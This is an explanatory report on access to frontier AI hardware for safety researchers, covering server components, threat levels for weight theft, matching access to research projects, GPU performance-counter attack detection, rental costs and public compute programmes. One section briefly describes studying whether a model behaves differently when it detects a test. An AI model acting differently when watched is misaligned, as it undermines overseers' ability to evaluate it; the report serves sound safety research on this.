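# Remote and on-site access to frontier AI hardware for safety researchers

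## What remote and on-site access mean

Much AI safety research needs computing hardware that the researcher does not own. The most capable models run on accelerators, which are chips (usually GPUs) built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A few companies, cloud providers and public computing centres hold most of the newest accelerators. An outside researcher who wants to examine a large model's internals while it runs, or test a new chip's security features, has to ask one of these owners for access. In this report, the host is the organisation that controls the hardware and grants access to it.

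A host can give a researcher access over a network, provide a desk at its premises, or let the researcher open the machine. People usually call these arrangements "remote" or "on-site", but those labels specify less about the access than they seem to. Looking at the parts of the machine makes it easier to see why.

### Inside an AI server

One example of frontier AI hardware is the DGX B300, a server that NVIDIA sells for AI work. It weighs 168 kg in the version with its own power supplies, draws about 14.5 kilowatts, and holds eight accelerators, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, sit in this memory while the model runs, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, needs about a terabyte. That is too much for one accelerator but fits in the eight accelerators' combined 2.3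 terabytes, so the model must be split across several, and the links between them matter nearly as much as the chips. In the B300, those links are a private high-speed network called NVLink, which runs through two switch chips.

Two conventional processors, called host processors, run the operating system and feed data to the accelerators. Eight network cards connect the server to neighbouring servers, and other cards carry storage and management traffic.

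Outsiders tend to forget the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on its own module with its own network socket. Through it, an administrator elsewhere can see the server's screen, type on its keyboard and attach storage, even when the rest of the machine is not working. The B300 will not start with fewer than three of its twelve power supplies running, for example, but the controller still works. Anyone who controls it remotely therefore has something close to physical possession of the server.

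Servers are mounted in racks, and in the newest designs a whole rack works as one machine. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 accelerators and 36 host processors in one rack, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*, the 72 accelerators behave as a single accelerator. Each has 3 terabytes per second of bandwidth to the others in the rack and 0.45 terabytes per second to the network outside it. A cluster is many racks joined by that slower network. NVIDIA describes a Japanese installation that will have 27,500 accelerators of this type. "Frontier-class hardware" means accelerators, servers and clusters of the kind used for the most capable current models.

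This report uses several terms for software and servers. Firmware is software that is stored in a device and runs beneath any operating system. A driver is a program that lets the operating system control a device such as an accelerator. A container packages a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs, though they all share the core of one operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software and has its own operating system, so several customers can share one server. Bare metal is a whole physical server let to one customer without a virtual machine layer. A tenant is a customer, either a person or an organisation, whose programs run on a machine that the host may also let to others.

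### Three questions in one phrase

The choice between remote and on-site access is about where the researcher works, but people often use it to settle how much of the machine the researcher controls and whose model runs on it as well.

The host can see and stop more when the researcher works on-site than when they connect remotely. On-site, the host can check the researcher's face against a passport, keep phones out of the room and watch the screen. With remote access, the host sees a login and some network traffic, and the system treats anyone who has the login as the researcher.

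Researchers can have different levels of control over a machine. Some can only send prompts to a model. Others run their own code in a container, administer a virtual machine, or rent bare metal and replace the operating system and drivers. Location is a poor guide to how much control a researcher has. A visitor at a terminal in the host's office may have only a chat window, while a remote bare-metal tenant controls nearly everything except the physical hardware. Only physical access to the hardware requires the researcher to be on site.

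Who has something to lose depends on whose model is running. If the researcher loads a model with publicly downloadable weights, the host has no secret in the accelerators' memory. If the model is the host's own and unreleased, its weights may be the most valuable thing in the building. If the researcher brings a confidential model, the researcher has reason to worry about the host's access to it.

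Access to a host's private model also varies in how much of the model the researcher can examine. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes a range from black-box access, which covers only inputs and outputs, to white-box access, which extends to the weights and internal computations. The paper also describes an intermediate level, "de facto white-box" access, which lets an evaluator indirectly run any process on the model but not copy its parameters. A host could offer this intermediate access in its office or over a network.

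With the questions apart, the three kinds of access are easier to define.

*Remote access* means using the hardware over a network from a place the host does not control. For example, a university group might log in to a distant cluster to record the internal activity of a public model too large for the group's own machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Tlaie and Farrell cite among projects for examining large models in depth, is roughly this kind of service.

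*On-site access* means working at premises the host controls, usually at a terminal, without touching the servers. An assessor might spend two weeks in a developer's office testing an unreleased model on a laptop the developer supplies. Outside assessors called embedded evaluators work inside an AI company on a standing basis, with some of an employee's access. The servers may be hundreds of kilometres away, so "on-site" often means the host's office rather than its data centre.

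*Hands-on access* is permission to open, rewire, measure or damage the hardware. An engineer might fit an interposer, a small circuit that sits between a chip and its socket or memory, to record the signals between a processor and its memory modules. Few hosts would allow that on a machine in service, which is the argument for setting machines aside as hardware testbeds.

"On-premises" is easily confused with "on-site". NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, which describes a cluster of B300 servers, uses "on-premises" to mean that the customer owns and manages the hardware, even if it is in a commercial data centre. A researcher can therefore have remote access to an on-premises cluster.

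### What is at stake

Four things can come to harm when a host lets a researcher in, and they do not all belong to the host.

An intruder can damage the hardware, tamper with it or use it for something else. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates the dangers of each type of access that outside evaluators of closed models might receive. The report was written for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with input from 39 experts and support from Google. It rates two dangers of access to computing infrastructure as high: stolen credentials and access that continues past its authorised period. It also rates infrastructure access as the hardest type to detect and revoke. These ratings are expert judgements, which the report calls indicative, and not counts of incidents.

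Hurel and colleagues rate read access to a model's internals as a high risk for theft, since it can allow someone to steal the weights directly. Their example of accidental exposure is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta distributed the model to approved outside researchers, and the whole model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A host that keeps the weights on its own machines and gives researchers remote or on-site access avoids this route to a leak, because it doesn't send out copies.

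Sharing a machine puts other tenants' data at risk. Tlaie and Farrell describe a testing environment used by several teams in which one wrong setting exposes evaluation data to unauthorized people. The other tenants had no say in the arrangement between host and researcher.

The fourth asset is the researcher's own tests and findings, which hosts have the least reason to think about. A developer that sees the test questions can train its model on them, and the test then measures very little. Findings can also do harm if the wrong people get them. Hurel and colleagues note that evaluation results reveal known vulnerabilities and defences, and they rate the risk of accidental exposure as high. On an ordinary server, the operator can read whatever a tenant runs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, using hardware features that encrypt a running program and isolate it from the machine's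 operator.

### Who might attack

A host needs a way to specify how strong an attacker it means to keep out. RAND, an American research organisation, defined five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. The wording below condenses the definitions as reproduced in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

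| Level | An operation roughly equal to, at most | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days, $1,000, no existing infrastructure or access | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by better ones |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000, some infrastructure of their own | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, major existing infrastructure; or an insider with far fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
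| OC4 | 100 people of varied professions, a year, $10 million, help from a state | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, state infrastructure built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

The OC scale rates operations, not organisations, so an untargeted attack by a skilled group counts as OC2. The top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets. Each level includes the capabilities of the levels below it.

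OC3 is the troubling row for research access because it includes insiders, and a host that admits a researcher creates an insider of sorts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that criminal syndicates and insiders share a level because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights puts "organizationally approved access", which would seem to include a guest's badge or login, in the same category as bribery and extortion. The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they agreed much less about what attackers at OC4 and OC5 can do, so claims about protection at those levels deserve more doubt.

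Tlaie and Farrell apply the five levels to remote evaluations and add a second scale for how much each threat depends on intent to harm. Accidentally posting an access key in public is an OC1 threat and requires no malice. Phishing an evaluator for a password is OC2, and a state breaking into the evaluation system to steal weights is OC5. They also put sabotage by a rogue contractor at OC1, because such a person has little organisational capacity. That placement looks wrong. Under RAND's definition, an insider belongs at OC3 because access makes up for the missing resources. A host that prepared for contractors only as OC1 threats would be underprotected.

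When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts how adversaries might obtain AI companies' research secrets, the experts judged attacks through exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and social engineering feasible even at OC1, the lowest level, because they exploit the defender's mistakes. Inexpensive attacks remain possible when people work on site. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

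### The case for each

Tlaie and Farrell describe on-site work as "the preferred but currently unfeasible format" for evaluating general-purpose models. They prefer it because it gives full control over access to weights and training data, lowers the risk that someone carries data away, and makes it easier to meet a particular jurisdiction's legal requirements. They say the obstacles are political. AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and governments may see foreign evaluators as spies or as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

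The same paper finds that a system of visits that developers and governments would be obliged to accept is not yet achievable. In the meantime, it recommends voluntary on-site evaluations, including by foreign organisations, and describes them as technically feasible and close to current practice. The obstacles to a mandatory system don't prevent a developer from hosting a visiting researcher next month.

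The argument for remote access is mostly that it lets more researchers take part. A host can issue logins more easily than it can find desks, and researchers who cannot get a visa or leave a teaching job for a month can still do the work. Tlaie and Farrell acknowledge this when they call remote evaluation a "scalable alternative", and most of their paper is about how to secure it. Edward Kembery, Ben Bucknall and Morgan Simpson, cited by Hurel and colleagues, warned in 2024 that overly strict access policies could "centralise power and stifle critical research". Hurel and colleagues want secure evaluation "at scale", and several of the technical controls they list, such as environments that block data export and credentials that expire automatically, work for both remote and on-site users.

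When the host already restricts what a researcher can do on the machine, the extra security from requiring on-site work depends on the threat. It helps a good deal against a phished password, since a login that works only from a supervised room is of little use to a thief elsewhere. It helps less against a dishonest researcher, who is already inside. Tlaie and Farrell base their ranking of the two formats on their judgement of plausible threat scenarios, without comparing how often each has failed.

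Their preference also assumes a proprietary model, whose owner has weights to protect. If the weights are public, the main security reason for a researcher to travel to the site no longer applies, unless the work involves physically handling the machine.

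## Working out what hardware and access a project needs

A researcher can work out what to request by starting with the measurement that would answer the research question, then identifying which part of the machine produces it. The result is more specific than a request for "access to a cluster," from which a host can learn little about what the project needs.

### The least access that answers the question

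To find out whether a model behaves differently during a test, a researcher could write matched pairs of prompts, one that looks like a test and one that looks like ordinary use, and compare the answers. This requires only a way to send prompts automatically and collect the replies.

A harder version of the question is whether the model detects the test internally even when its answers give no sign of it. To study this, the researcher has to run code alongside the model to read its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a text. To show that the activations cause the behaviour, the researcher must also change them mid-run and see whether the answers change. This work still doesn't require control over the operating system or opening a server.

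Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, call the target "minimally sufficient access", meaning the least access that lets researchers do their work. Limiting access this way leaves the host with less to secure. For example, a project that needs only outputs avoids the high theft risk that Hurel and colleagues associate with reading a model's internals.

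The principle assumes that the researcher knows the question in advance, which is often untrue of exploratory work. A researcher may find an odd pattern in the outputs in week three and need the activations to make sense of it. Naming the likely follow-up measurement in the original request lets the host decide on it early.

The table applies this reasoning to eight kinds of project. Bucknall and Trager's findings support the access needs for output testing, interpretability and fine-tuning. The other entries follow from how the machines work, and all the scales are rough.

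| Project | Layer of the machine needed | Scale | Is remote access enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model by its outputs | The model's prompt interface | No hardware if the host runs the model; otherwise enough accelerators to hold it | Yes |
| Interpretability on open weights | The model's internal values, through the researcher's own code in a container | One accelerator for a small model; one or two servers for a trillion parameters | Yes, if the analysis runs beside the accelerators |
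| Fine-tuning | The weights and the training program | One accelerator for a small model; dozens of servers to retrain every weight of a very large one | Yes |
| Large training runs | Many servers, with the fast network and storage that join them | Hundreds or thousands of accelerators | Yes |
| Performance-counter studies | Counters inside the accelerator, through the driver | One accelerator of each type under study | Yes, if the host turns the counters on |
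| Memory-fault and firmware research | Memory cells; device firmware | One server with no other tenants | Partly: someone on site must be able to replace a dead part |
| Power and network measurement | Power supplies, sensors, cables and switches | One server for power; at least two for network traffic | For built-in sensors, yes; finer readings need instruments on the machine |
| Physical attack research | Circuit boards, chip pins and memory connections | One server or board, which may not survive | No |

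Power measurement falls between remote and on-site work, because a technician can clamp a meter onto a cable once and the researcher can then read it from anywhere. Firmware is risky to change remotely, because a faulty version can leave a board unable to start and a remote user may have no way to repair it. A host's contract may also bar some of these projects, even when they are technically possible.

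### What researchers said they needed

In April 2023 Bucknall and Trager collected 66 AI safety papers and recorded what access each had used. They distinguished five kinds of access: sampling (sending prompts and collecting output), fine-tuning (further training), inspecting a model's internals, modifying those internals, and background information or materials such as the training data. They also interviewed 12 AI researchers.

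Almost every paper involved sampling from a model, but other needs differed by field. Nearly three-quarters of the papers on alignment (making models behave as their users want) involved fine-tuning a model. Inspecting and modifying a model's internals, especially its activations, was most common in papers on interpretability (explaining how a model works inside). None of the 25 interpretability papers relied only on an API, the interface through which programs send prompts to a hosted model. Fourteen used a model built by the researchers' own organisation, nine used open models, and two combined sources.

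Employment made a large difference. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 studied in-house models. Only one of the 18 academic papers did.

These counts show what access people had, which may be less than they needed. The sample also leans towards insiders, because Bucknall and Trager began with papers from five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them. The interviews are better evidence of what was missing. Seven of the 12 researchers, all of them academics, said access was a main factor in which projects they could pursue. Eight said they lacked important information about the models they studied. In one published case, an author attributed a model's behaviour to a training method and later learned that the developer had not used it on that model.

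Researchers who tested models by their outputs had fewer complaints, though a PhD student said that collecting enough output for statistically significant results could get expensive.

Seven interviewees brought up abilities that appear only in larger models. One interviewee was studying variable binding, in which the user tells a model that *x* stands for some word and then uses *x* in its place. GPT-4 managed this easily, but an open model with 20 billion parameters struggled. The researcher wondered whether it was worth looking for the mechanism behind a skill that the open model barely had.

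Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" offering fine-tuning, more detail about each model, families of related models, and versions that stay available after newer ones come out. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) also called for stable versions and a structured access programme. Stability also matters when booking hardware, because a three-month study of a host's own model may be worthless if the host replaces the model in month two.

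The 2023 findings are out of date in one respect, because anyone can now download a very large model. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion parameters, fifty times as many as the open model that struggled with variable binding. Outside researchers may lack access to the hardware needed to run it.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators of closed models still often get limited access, limited information and little time. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap in access between a developer's employees and outsiders could widen. Its author wants outsiders to have the same models as insiders, partly so that the models can help them do safety research. Bucknall and Trager's survey did not measure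 this need.

### Fitting a model into memory

Any project that runs its own model first needs to calculate whether the weights fit in memory. A model with one trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2, needs 1,000 GB at one byte per parameter. A common server with eight 80 GB NVIDIA H100 accelerators has 640 GB, which is 360 GB too little. Akamai's *Cloud GPU Pricing* lists a server with eight newer 96 GB accelerators, but that has only 768 GB. Two H100 servers have 1,280 GB, which leaves 280 GB for the model's intermediate results. These grow with the length of the text and the number of texts the model processes at once. A single DGX B300, with 2.3 TB, has ample room.

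Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves arithmetic but very little memory, because the next token may need different parameters, so all of them have to stay loaded.

A researcher can shrink the model by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per parameter, the weights take 500 GB and fit in one H100 server with 140 GB to spare. The rounding changes the model slightly, which may not matter to someone comparing answers. But someone studying the internals would be studying the compressed model, and would need to check the main results against the original.

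Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common method of retraining every weight needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the program stores the weights in two formats, along with the pending corrections and running averages of past ones. A trillion-parameter model therefore needs about 16,000 GB, or 200 H100s in 25 servers, before any working memory. Many fine-tuning projects avoid this by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of added ones, which needs little more memory than running the model. Whether this is enough depends on the research question. A study of how easily someone could train away a model's safeguards might start by training only added weights, but if that failed to remove the safeguards, full retraining might still succeed.

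### Why the analysis has to sit near the accelerators

An interpretability project can run into a second limit after the model fits. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a model has 60 layers, that each layer produces 8,192 numbers per token, and that each number takes two bytes:

60 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 983,040 bytes, or about 1 MB per token

Ten million tokens, a modest amount of text for this kind of study, then produce about 9.8 TB. That is nearly ten times the size of the trillion-parameter model in the last example, and more than the 6.1 TB of storage that comes with Akamai's eight-accelerator server.

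Sending the 9.8 TB of activations back to the researcher would take about 22 hours over a connection that sustains one gigabit per second, and about nine days at a tenth of that speed. The transfer fee may be small: $49 at Akamai's list price of half a cent per gigabyte. On a host that protects private weights, a bigger obstacle is the egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a system in a given time. Any cap tight enough to stop someone from copying a 1 TB model will also stop a researcher from exporting the activations.

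Researchers can avoid this by running the analysis beside the accelerators and copying out only the results. Many studies train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether the model is answering truthfully. A linear probe needs about one number for each activation in its layer. Probes for all 60 layers, stored at two bytes per number, would take about 1 MB, the same as the activations for a single token. Bucknall and Trager point out that someone can train a probe this way without seeing the exact activation values. A host could therefore run the researcher's probe code on a private model and release only the trained probes.

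When the project does need raw activations, saving only one layer, chosen in advance, instead of 60 cuts the total to about 164 GB, which fits on a laptop.

### Research that depends on hardware signals

Some projects need signals from the accelerator itself. In *ShadowScope*, Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues (2025) used performance counters to try to detect when an attacker had interfered with a program running on a GPU. These counters are circuits that count events such as instructions executed or reads from memory, and programmers normally use them to find out why a program is slow.

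The team first ran trusted programs and recorded the counters over time as a reference. They placed a short marker routine before and after each step. The marker causes a recognisable spike in one counter, so the monitoring software can find where each step begins and ends. The software then compares each step of a later run with the reference, allowing for small delays. A correlation above 0.8 counts as a match, and four mismatches in a row raise an alarm.

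On a Tesla V100, an older data-centre GPU, the researchers read counters for instructions executed, reads from main memory, writes to it, and the rare type of memory operation that the markers use. They tested a buffer overflow attack, in which oversized input overwrites part of a program and redirects it. The method caught 96% of attacked runs on average but also flagged 9% of normal ones. When the attack made a neural network skip some of its layers, the method caught 95% of attacked runs and flagged 2% of normal ones. On a GeForce RTX 4060, a consumer card, the researchers read counters for memory and cache traffic and detected nearly every run of two memory attacks, with false alarms in about 4% of normal runs.

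Short programs caused most of the trouble, because the software could read the counters fewer than 20 times during some steps. Other programs running on the same GPU also blurred the traces, which is a good reason to do this work on a machine with no other tenants. Almusaddar and colleagues designed a faster version that does the checking inside the GPU, but it would need a new chip, so no host can offer it today.

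An ordinary cloud tenant often cannot read these counters. According to Almusaddar and colleagues, software access is often disabled because the counters can leak information about other programs. NVIDIA's Linux driver reserves them for administrators by default. A bare-metal tenant is the administrator and can change the setting, while a tenant in a container has to ask the host. Even with access, NVIDIA's profiler covers only work in its own GPU context, roughly the same running program, so a tenant cannot use it to monitor other tenants. Before committing to three months, a researcher can rent the machine for an hour and run the profiler to check that the counters are readable.

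### What the hardware costs

The H100 is convenient for comparing prices because so many companies rent it out. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per accelerator per hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The two figures come from different data, so the gap between them doesn't show how large a discount a customer can expect to negotiate.

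The index covers "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out accelerators. The largest general-purpose clouds can charge far more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (July 2026) lists an eight-H100 server on Google Cloud at $88.49 an hour, or about $11.06 per accelerator. It lists some H100s on small clouds and marketplaces at less than $1.50 an hour.

Newer accelerators cost even more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B300 at $10.85 an hour on 28 November. The totals below cover 90 days (2,160 hours) of continuous rental and are rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

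| Hardware | Hourly price | Date of price | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, completed-rental index | $2.74 | 16 October 2026 | $5,900 |
| One H100, median advertised price | $3.53 | Week of 12 October 2026 | $7,600 |
| Eight H100s at the median advertised price | $28.24 | Week of 12 October 2026 | $61,000 |
| Eight-H100 server, Google Cloud | $88.49 | July 2026 | $191,100 |
| Eight 96 GB accelerators, Akamai | $24.00 | List price, undated | $51,800 |
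| Eight B300s | $86.80 | 28 November 2026 | $187,500 |

Few projects need their largest machine for the whole 90 days. For example, a three-month interpretability study of a trillion-parameter open model needs 16 H100s only for its main experiment. The researcher first spends ten weeks writing and testing the code on a smaller model, using one H100 for 40 hours a week. Those 400 hours cost about $1,400 at the advertised median. The main experiment then runs on all 16 H100s around the clock for two weeks, using 5,376 accelerator-hours at a cost of about $19,000. Adding 50% for failed runs and price rises brings the budget to about $30,600. Keeping the 16 H100s for the full 90 days would cost about $122,000.

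The allowance for price rises is reasonable. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported in the spring of 2026 that the hourly price of NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, which include the B200 and B300, had doubled since February, and that the H100's had risen 63% in a month. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* later reported that H100 prices had risen 35% since January, so they must have fallen back at some point. It put the rise for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, at 160%. A project that budgets using last year's prices could run out of money halfway through its main experiment.

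Even a project with enough money may not find hardware to rent. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes clusters as hard to rent. In China, SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* describes a customer who in early September offered up to 100,000 yuan a month per H100 server for three months, well above the highest price on SMM's index, and found no supplier. A researcher whose plan depends on two weeks with 16 linked accelerators should reserve them before starting the ten weeks of preparation.

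Chinese prices also allow a rough comparison between renting and buying. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports an offer to sell a complete H100 server for 3.4 million yuan, equal to 40 months' rent at the highest rate at the time, 85,000 yuan a month. SMM cautions that a single quote does not establish a market price, but the ratio is similar for the H200. SMM's *H200 SXM outright purchase price rises for three consecutive sessions* reports a purchase price of 5.45 million yuan, equal to about 39 to 42 months' rent at 130,000 to 140,000 yuan a month.

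On those figures, buying a server for a three-month project is worth considering only if the owner can sell it afterwards. If the H100 server loses value evenly over six years, it would lose about 142,000 yuan in three months, compared with 255,000 yuan in rent. The owner still has to find the 3.4 million yuan, pay for power, space and repairs, and bear the risk that the resale price falls. A university that already has a machine room might manage this, but a small research group probably couldn't. Buying makes most sense for hands-on work, since few rental companies will let someone take a server apart, though a researcher who destroys a board can't count on resale.

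### When an older or smaller machine will do

Older accelerators are much cheaper to rent. In November 2026, the median advertised price was $5.45 an hour for GPU models released since 2024, $1.60 for those from 2020 to 2023, and $1.06 for older ones (Sarı, 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*). These figures are a rough guide to the saving because the groups mix consumer cards with data-centre accelerators.

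A cheap machine is enough for writing and debugging code, and for studying any model that fits on it. It can also be used to develop methods for larger models. Before using a small model as a substitute for a larger one, the researcher should check that it shows the behaviour being studied. The model that struggled with variable binding would have failed that check, and a detailed account of its internals might have explained little about how GPT-4 performs the task.

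Other results depend on the hardware used. Some faults in large training runs appear only when hundreds of accelerators exchange data in sync, so a run without faults on one server is weak evidence that a cluster will run without them. Firmware flaws may be specific to one product. NVIDIA introduced confidential computing on its accelerators with the H100, so researchers can't test it on the older A100.

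The detection rates in *ShadowScope* may not hold on other GPUs. Almusaddar and colleagues tested memory attacks on a consumer card with GDDR6 memory, while the H100 and B300 use a different, stacked kind called HBM. GPUs also differ in which counters a researcher can read and which of them the software can read together. The results are good evidence that the method can work, but someone who wanted to use it on a B300 would have to record new references and measure the error rates again. If they had already worked out the method on an older card, they would need to rent only one B300, perhaps for a few days.

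## Checking who may use the hardware and for what

Once researchers know what machine a project needs, they have to find a host whose rules allow the work. Programme rules determine who may apply. Acceptable-use terms limit what successful applicants may run, and can rule out even harmless experiments. Export law limits whom the host may admit, so a permitted experiment can stall because of the nationality of the student who would run it.

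### Public programmes and their conditions

In the United States, the main public route is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on computers that federal agencies and companies provide. Every user must work through an eligible organisation physically based in the US, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). This rules out an American who works for a charity in London. Only a few of the machines require US citizenship, so a Brazilian student at a university in Texas can take part.

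Argonne, a US national laboratory that contributes machines to NAIRR, says in ALCF's *NAIRR Program* that eligible organisations include universities, non-profits, government agencies, and small companies with federal grants. Neither NAIRR nor the UK programme considers requests from personal email addresses, so an independent researcher needs an institution to take them on.

A standard NAIRR award lasts 12 months. The proposal is under three pages, at least two reviewers read it, and the applicant hears back within three months. Setting up the account takes another one to three weeks. A start-up award covers one machine for up to three months, and reviewers answer within two weeks. Dahan and colleagues recommend using a start-up award to measure how much computing time the full project will need, since reviewers often see requests that don't show how the amount was calculated.

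NAIRR's 2024 call listed AI safety as a focus area. The January 2026 list has "interpretability, security and trust" instead, so it would help applicants to describe their work in those terms. The committee that reads proposals and matches them to machines includes someone from every resource provider, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher who plans to test one of those companies' models can ask NAIRR to hide the proposal from non-government partners, but only if it requests only government-funded resources.

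These rules may change soon. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced a permanent operations centre for NAIRR. The San Diego supercomputer centre will run it and receive $35 million over five years (SDSC, 2026). The pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by the time of the announcement, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

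The British counterpart is the AI Research Resource (AIRR), which consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and Zenith in Cambridge, built with AMD and Dell. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from the public research funder UKRI, describes the easiest way in, the Gateway route. Each project gets up to 10,000 GPU hours to use within three months. The full allocation equals four or five GPUs running continuously for that period. It would cover the trillion-parameter interpretability study costed in the previous section, which needed 5,776 hours, or 8,664 with its allowance for failed runs.

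The project lead must have a contract with their organisation that lasts longer than the project. A doctoral student without one will need a supervisor to lead. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* also requires the work to take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. UKRI expects successful applicants to get access about a month after applying. When demand is high, it allocates some places by lottery, with priority for first-time users, so a good application can fail by chance, and UKRI does not carry it over to the next round.

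Larger British grants have been harder to fit to safety work. The UK government's *AI Open Access call*, which closed on 17 July 2026, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI. The maximum is enough to run 160 GPUs for a year. The University of Bristol's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* listed scientific fields such as materials, fusion and medicine as its priority areas. Yet AI safety research comes first among the purposes of the grant that paid for the machine, according to the university's *Schedule 1*. An applicant whose project doesn't fit the current calls can reasonably cite that wording when asking the university or UKRI about other ways to get access.

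In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a partnership of the EU and participating states, lets researchers use its supercomputers free of charge. Its AI Factories, support centres built around those machines, run several calls for applications. Three are mainly for industry, and the smallest of these, Playground, offers access within two working days, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. Academics and public bodies apply through a separate call, described in EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). That call grants six months of access, starting at most a month after each cut-off date.

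That call is open to organisations in EU member states and in countries associated with Horizon 2020, an earlier EU research programme, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories*. The FAQ's list of eligible countries for EuroHPC's older machines includes the UK, Switzerland, Israel, Turkey and Tunisia, but not the United States, India or China.

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, has run a cluster for safety researchers. It had 256 A100s in 2023 and was free to accepted projects. Applicants don't have to present a safety project as industrial policy or basic science. A100s lack confidential computing, so researchers who need it would need to ask what hardware the centre has now.

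Commercial cloud providers sell to almost anyone who can pay and passes their account checks. Amazon Web Services mostly rents accelerators in virtual machines, while Oracle also rents whole eight-H100 servers as bare metal.

The table compares these routes. Its entries on administrator rights, counters and firmware describe usual practice for each kind of machine, so a researcher should confirm them with the host.

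| Route | Who may apply | Size and length | Administrator rights | Performance counters and firmware | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR research award | Researchers working through an eligible US-based organisation | Set for each project; 12 months | No on shared supercomputers; yes on Chameleon, a bare-metal research cloud | Counters by arrangement; firmware closed on shared machines | Research products must be openly available |
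| AIRR Gateway | UK organisations; the lead needs a contract that outlasts the project | 10,000 GPU hours; 3 months | No | Counters by arrangement; firmware closed | On Isambard-AI, must disseminate useful results |
| EuroHPC AI for Science | Mainly academic and public bodies in eligible countries | Varies by machine; 6 months | No | Counters by arrangement; firmware closed | Must acknowledge EuroHPC and submit a report |
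| EuroHPC AI Factories, industrial calls | Companies in eligible countries | From small trials to over 50,000 GPU hours; up to a year | No | Counters by arrangement; firmware closed | Must acknowledge EuroHPC and submit a report |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Safety researchers whose projects the centre accepts | Set for each project | No | Counters by arrangement; firmware closed | Agree with the centre |
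| Amazon Web Services | Paying customers | Whatever the customer buys | Yes, inside the virtual machine | Some counters; firmware closed | None |
| Oracle bare metal | Paying customers | Whatever the customer buys | Yes, on the whole server | Counters yes; firmware only with permission | None, but limits on publishing performance tests |

The lack of administrator rights doesn't matter for most studies of model behaviour or internals, but it matters a great deal for the counter studies and firmware research described earlier. Chameleon is the only entry on NAIRR's list that Dahan and colleagues describe as a bare-metal cloud, so it is the first option for a US-based hardware researcher to check, although its machines may not include the newest accelerators.

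### Terms that catch safety research

Hosts write acceptable-use terms with spammers, thieves and careless users in mind, but the terms also affect safety projects. One example is the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, which every user of Isambard-AI must accept.

The person who clicks "accept" on the terms enters a contract on behalf of their institution and guarantees that they have the authority to do so. Few doctoral students have that authority, so a student should ask the university's contracts office before accepting.

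Users agree not to "try to breach/subvert its security or use resources which aren't assigned to you". This rule clearly bars trying to read another tenant's memory, and the terms contain no exception for researchers who intend to report what they find. Memory-fault research on a shared machine would also breach the ban on corrupting other users' data. It is less clear whether the terms bar a counter study. Reading counters for one's own program harms nobody, but turning them on without permission could count as subverting security.

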